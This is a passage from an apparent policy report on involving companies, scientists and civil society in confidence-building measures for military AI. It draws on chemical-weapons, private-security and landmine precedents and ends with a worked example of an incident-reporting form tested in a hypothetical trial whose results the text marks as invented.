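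| Consulted | Comments on a draft, though officials may ignore it | Nothing | The same |
| Designing together | Writes some of the questions and tries them out | A bad question, by showing that it fails | Perhaps further advice |
| Owning together | Votes on the form and on later changes | A change, if it finds allies | A share of the costs, the work and the blame |

A company may attend many meetings and still only comment. The degree of participation can also differ between parts of a norm. For example, engineers and officers might design the questions together, while governments alone decide which accidents to report. Current forums on military AI mostly inform or consult outsiders, although the companies contributing to UNIDIR's planned industry guidelines have a role closer to joint design.

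### Does joint work build trust?

In her 2024 report, Puscas writes that there is no universal recipe for choosing confidence-building measures, but that the procedures behind them "must be jointly developed and applied" to create trust and mutual understanding. People who write a procedure together learn what the others mean by its words, so they are less likely to be confused by a message in a crisis. They may also find it harder to dismiss the procedure later as somebody else's rule. This second effect is less certain, because Russia helped write the Vienna Document and still stopped sharing information under it.

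Puscas discusses joint work between states. An earlier UNIDIR study, *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), also considers the rest of society. It lists eleven characteristics of successful CBMs. One is that a measure should be "locally owned", because its long-term success depends on the commitment of the people it targets. Another is that governments should engage with the broader society. The list comes from a 2012 OSCE guide to non-military measures. It supports shared ownership of military measures only by analogy, because a software company cannot own a hotline between two armies in the way that two divided communities can own a shared market.

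The study is more useful on how to involve technical experts. It points out that in 1976 a Group of Scientific Experts began studying how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, twenty years before states concluded the treaty. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons had no such body in 2020. Some states brought academics on their delegations, but most other interested scientists took part through campaign groups. On cybersecurity, states held their first informal consultations with outsiders in December 2019, 21 years after the first UN resolution on the subject.

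Much of the relevant knowledge about AI has moved from universities to companies, so a government that puts a company engineer on its delegation may have a conflict of interest or seem to have one. Some companies are also state-owned, so "industry" would mean different things in different delegations.

Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that scientists from different countries exchange findings early, before an application is developed commercially or built into a military system. The exchanges could then stay unclassified and suffer less from political tension. Prize competitions could award points for international cooperation. Students could also be required to consider what their inventions mean for international security, as entrants in a yearly synthetic biology contest already are. The study adds that such efforts will affect stability only if governments recognise and support them.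 These efforts would also come too early to explain accidents, which happen after armed forces start using a system.

### Three precedents

Outsiders have shared in security norms before, with very different powers.

| | Chemical inspections | Private security companies | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | States, with help from industry and scientists | States wrote the Montreux Document. Companies, states and civil society shaped a later code and its association | States, working closely with campaigners |
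| Who decided | States | States on the document, and all three groups in the association | States |
| Who looks after them | An international agency, with help from industry | The association | States, with a separate monitor run by campaigners |
| Outsiders' highest degree | Designing together | Owning together | Designing together, plus a monitor of their own |

### The chemical industry and the inspectors

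The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets international inspectors into commercial plants because some chemicals with everyday uses can also be used in weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the chemical industry's main worry was that inspectors from rival countries would learn trade secrets.

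Scientists worked on how to verify a chemical weapons ban years before the chemical industry agreed to a solution. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) recounts that in the early 1970s SIPRI gathered experts from East and West to study whether tracking phosphorus could show that nobody was making nerve agents. From 1974 Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, held workshops and arranged visits to chemical plants. These meetings let negotiators discuss matters that were not yet ready for official talks.

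Governments also rehearsed inspections. One report to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, describes a trial at a working plant. The inspection was hard because the plant stood inside a large industrial complex and the chemical in question was a common commercial product. A list of the Conference's papers includes a report that Germany and Britain submitted in February 1991 on two joint practice "challenge" inspections, the kind that one state demands when it suspects another.

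In September 1989, representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers met in Canberra and pledged their support for a treaty banning chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* noted that the major producers had previously disagreed about inspections. The final text lets a state facing a challenge inspection manage inspectors' access to protect its secrets, and plants can cover sensitive equipment. President Clinton (1993), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, credited the industry with a "crucial role" in the provisions on secrets. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* (FAS), a White House fact sheet from the ratification debate, quotes the main American trade association as saying "we helped write the provisions".

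Industry seems to have remained satisfied. Some ten years after the treaty took effect, *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), reported that no major problem had arisen over confidential information. The ICCA is an interested party, but its industry would have suffered from any leaks. Companies had come to regard routine inspections as a confidence-building measure rather than a way to catch violators.

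Besides having helped design the treaty, American chemical companies had a commercial reason to support it. The White House warned in its fact sheet that if the United States stayed out, the treaty's trade restrictions could cost them $600 million a year in sales. Not all American businesses agreed. At a 1997 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents warned of unconstitutional searches and industrial espionage.

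The talks on inspections for biological weapons are a useful comparison. Seachrist reported in BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that the industry had heard no response to its concerns for six weeks before a draft on inspections went to the negotiators. An industry source complained that no one could explain how the inspections would help. In 2001 the United States rejected both the draft protocol and the format of the negotiations (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*).

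The comparison suggests that consulting an industry without designing the rules jointly can lose its support, but it does not show that this caused the protocol to fail. Biological plants are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American negotiator Donald Mahley, who called the chemical convention an "albatross" around the neck of the biological talks because many people treated it as a model. Governments that copied the chemical rules would have skipped the years of plant visits and rehearsals that had made those rules workable. CSIS drew a similar conclusion and asked more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections for biological sites.

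The practice of rehearsing carries over to AI better than the inspections do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the chemical regime as a model even where harmful uses look like legitimate ones and production is easy to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws a parallel between advanced chips and nuclear material, because authorities can count both and few suppliers make them. Neither parallel helps much with a small program on a drone. AI suppliers also have different interests from the chemical makers at Canberra, who had little to gain from poison gas and a reputation to protect. Many AI suppliers earn money from the armed forces whose accidents the norms would cover.

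### Private security companies

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. A year later, 17 states, brought together by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross, agreed on the Montreux Document. It restates the legal duties states already have when they hire armed contractors and recommends good practices, but creates no new duties.

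Companies then signed an international code of conduct, and in 2013 governments, companies and civil society groups founded an association in Geneva to oversee it. Its board has twelve seats, four for each group, so no group has a majority. The association is the clearest case of co-ownership among the three precedents.

More than 700 companies had signed the code when the association opened, but only about 135 became founding members. Signing required little of a company, while membership meant fees and outside scrutiny. Some of the others may have been too small to bother joining, but the drop suggests that the number of signatures on a code for AI companies would be a poor measure of their commitment.

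Membership of the International Code of Conduct Association, which oversees private security companies, gained much of its value from customers. The US State Department made it a condition of major protection contracts, and Swiss law requires it of security companies that work abroad from Switzerland. Defence ministries could do the same with AI, for instance by buying only from suppliers that agree to hand over accident data. But the association governs only companies, its main penalty is expulsion, and companies can choose not to join, as Russia's Wagner Group did. A similar body for AI would help governments keep their promises, but it would not settle disputes between rival states.

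### The campaign against landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. States first dealt with mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed only to restrict them. That October, Canada invited governments to sign a treaty banning mines completely by the end of 1997. Austria drafted a text, and the campaign attended the final negotiations as an observer that could speak but not vote. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exemptions, including one for Korea, did not get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

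In 2020 Persi Paoli and colleagues called the campaign to ban landmines instrumental in the adoption of the mine ban treaty. Since 1999 the campaign's researchers have published a yearly report on who uses, makes and destroys mines, which often reveals more than governments' own declarations. Member states have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, published by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, concludes that successful arms control combines the aims of states with humanitarian ones, and that the humanitarian aims need people to keep championing them.

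The two agreements on mines came only a year and a half apart, so comparing them shows what each method could achieve. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined the CCW rules but have never joined the campaign's treaty, which was much stronger. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the treaty.

The landmine model suits a treaty on autonomous weapons better than it suits confidence-building measures (CBMs). A mine ban can do good without the great powers, because each member that gives up mines makes some fields safer, but a CBM such as a hotline is useless unless the states at both ends take part. A yearly report by independent researchers could be useful for both the treaty and CBMs.

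### What real ownership would require

**Capacity.** Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, starts from the position of the many states that will buy advanced military AI and not build it. Argüello, who founded the NPSGLOBAL Foundation and spoke at the Geneva exchanges in June, warns that such a state may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". She wants a state to be able to answer five questions before it signs a contract:

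1. Who controls updates and remote access?
2. Which foreign laws or government orders bind the supplier?
3. Can the state audit, test and explain the system?
4. Who reports, investigates and stops the system after an incident?
5. Can the state leave without losing capacity of its own?

A ministry that cannot answer the fourth question cannot fill in an incident form, even if it helped write the form. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem. At its second review conference, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) complained that over half of the member states had not yet passed the laws needed to carry it out.

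Argüello lists nine capacities that states need, from shared terms to the safe retirement of old systems. She proposes that a "multi-stakeholder and State-led" process produce a minimum package of help, including model contract clauses, templates for incident reports and voluntary exercises. She would build up states' ability to judge and supervise AI before helping them get sensitive capabilities. That order is sensible for safety, but a government that already suspects richer countries of withholding technology may see it as another excuse to do so. She does not estimate the package's cost or say who would pay.

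Argüello also partly disagrees that joint procedures are meant to build trust. She sees their immediate aim as predictability, and says cooperation need not "force trust-building where trust does not exist". If she is right, states should judge a joint procedure by whether officers can use it under pressure, even if it does not increase trust between the two sides.

Shared ownership of norms includes a say over the agenda. States that build AI may want to discuss escalation between great powers, while states that buy it may care more about a supplier changing their software remotely. If only the large producers choose the topics, a group could leave out remote changes even if all its members jointly designed how it works. A simple safeguard would be to let any three members, including non-governmental ones, put a topic on the agenda.

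Microsoft helped to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the 2020 study and the later work on CBMs. A company can influence a text without editing it if the secretariat could not survive without its money. If one company paid half of a $2 million budget, its departure would close the office. A rule that no donor may pay more than a tenth would limit the loss to $200,000. Contributions should also go into a common fund, so that donors cannot choose which questions get an answer.

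**Protection of secrets.** Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the conflict between openness and secrecy that CNAS (2022) describes for arms control in general. They wrote protections for secrets into the treaty, and governments rehearsed inspections before it took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that companies could manage the risk of espionage with good preparation, and that inspections might add only marginally to that risk because spies had many other methods. Military software is more sensitive than most chemical plants, so participants should jointly own the blank form and leave the completed ones to governments.

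Companies and campaigners from friendly countries can write an excellent text that no rival state will use. At least two states that are wary of each other should therefore help write the first draft. Their involvement will probably weaken the text, as happened with the rules on mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

### What sharing ownership could cost

Broad participation, which critics call slow, seems to delay talks less than the need for rivals to agree. The mine ban treaty took fourteen months from Canada's invitation to signature, with campaigners closely involved. The chemical weapons talks lasted about two decades, but the Office of Technology Assessment links their late progress to the waning of the Cold War and Iraq's use of gas against Iran.

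Shared ownership can also blur responsibility. If a company, a ministry and a research institute all approve a procedure and it fails in a crisis, each may blame the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided much of this problem because, although companies helped to design its rules, each government is responsible for every company on its territory, including foreign-owned ones. The same arrangement would suit AI. A supplier might have to explain a failure to its customer, but the customer's government would be responsible for explaining it to neighbouring states.

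Military secrecy is harder to overcome. Persi Paoli and colleagues call military AI a "double black box", because people cannot easily see how the software works and armed forces seldom let outsiders look. They doubt that third-party oversight, which some civilian agencies use, is feasible for many military systems. Outsiders can still design and test procedures using invented incidents, much as the chemical negotiators rehearsed theirs at ordinary plants. These tests will miss some faults that appear only in classified systems, so officers with access should repeat the tests in private.

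A text that must satisfy generals, companies and campaigners may require very little of anyone. The Montreux Document added no duties, though its supporters would point out that it led to an association that did. States could plan for this risk by agreeing on a short compulsory core and an optional stricter part. A supplier or government that refused the optional part would at least have to do so openly.

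### A worked example: an incident-reporting form

The form below applies these lessons to military AI. It is meant to help the receiving government tell an accident from an attack. States would send it when an AI system did something nobody ordered, or gave false information, and another country might mistake the result for a deliberate act.

| Stage | States | Companies | Scientists, operators and civil society | Last word |
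|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Officers from six states | Two engineers from suppliers | Two independent engineers, two former operators, one humanitarian lawyer | The group, which publishes any dissent |
| Test | Duty officers act as senders and receivers | Provide realistic system logs | A university runs the trial | The university, using pass marks set beforehand |
| Decide | Adopt the form or decline | Publish objections | Publish objections | Each government, for itself |
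| Use | Send and answer forms | Give logs to their own customer | No role in live cases | The sending government |
| Revise | Approve any new duty | Propose technical changes | Repeat the trial every year | The group on wording, states on duties |

**Drafting.** The six states should include two rivals and two that buy most of their AI. Suppliers would hold two of the thirteen seats, so they could explain the technology without controlling the text. The first page of the form would record where and when the incident happened, whether the system has stopped and whom to call. An officer could send it within the hour. A second page, due within thirty days, would cover causes. Accepted answers would include a supplier's update, tampering, an operator who trusted the software too much, and "not yet known".

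**Testing.** The university would write twelve incidents, of which eight are accidents and four are attacks disguised as accidents. Ten teams of officers would judge them from an ordinary message and ten others from the completed form. With invented results, the trial might look like this:

| | Ordinary message | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Real accidents judged to be accidents | 40 of 80 (50%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
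| Attacks judged to be accidents | 10 of 40 (25%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

With the form, officers recognise many more accidents, but they also mistake more attacks for accidents. With the ordinary message, they were twice as likely to reach a verdict of "accident" after a real accident as after an attack. With the form they are only about one and a half times as likely, so the verdict is less informative. The drafters would then have to add questions that an attacker would not want to answer, such as which systems the software had entered, and run the trial again. Twelve incidents are too few for precise results, but they are enough to reveal a weakness this large.

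Only governments would adopt the form, because only they can promise to send it. Each would decide for itself, and the form would apply between any two that had adopted it, so no state could block the others. Two neighbours could start before the great powers did. Governments would have to answer published objections in writing, which would give companies and campaigners more influence than consultation usually does, but less than a vote would.

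Governments would send completed forms directly to each other. The secretariat would keep the blank form, the glossary and a public count of how many forms states had sent. Each government that adopted the form would require its suppliers by contract to deliver the relevant logs within a day. The common fund would pay to train duty officers in countries that could not afford the training.

The group would revise unclear wording every year after the repeat trial, without waiting for a diplomatic conference. Biological weapons declarations show the danger of leaving categories unchanged for five years at a time. A change that required states to report more would apply only to governments that consented to it, and the others would keep using the previous version. The university would run the trial on both versions so that governments considering a switch could see whether the new one worked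 better.
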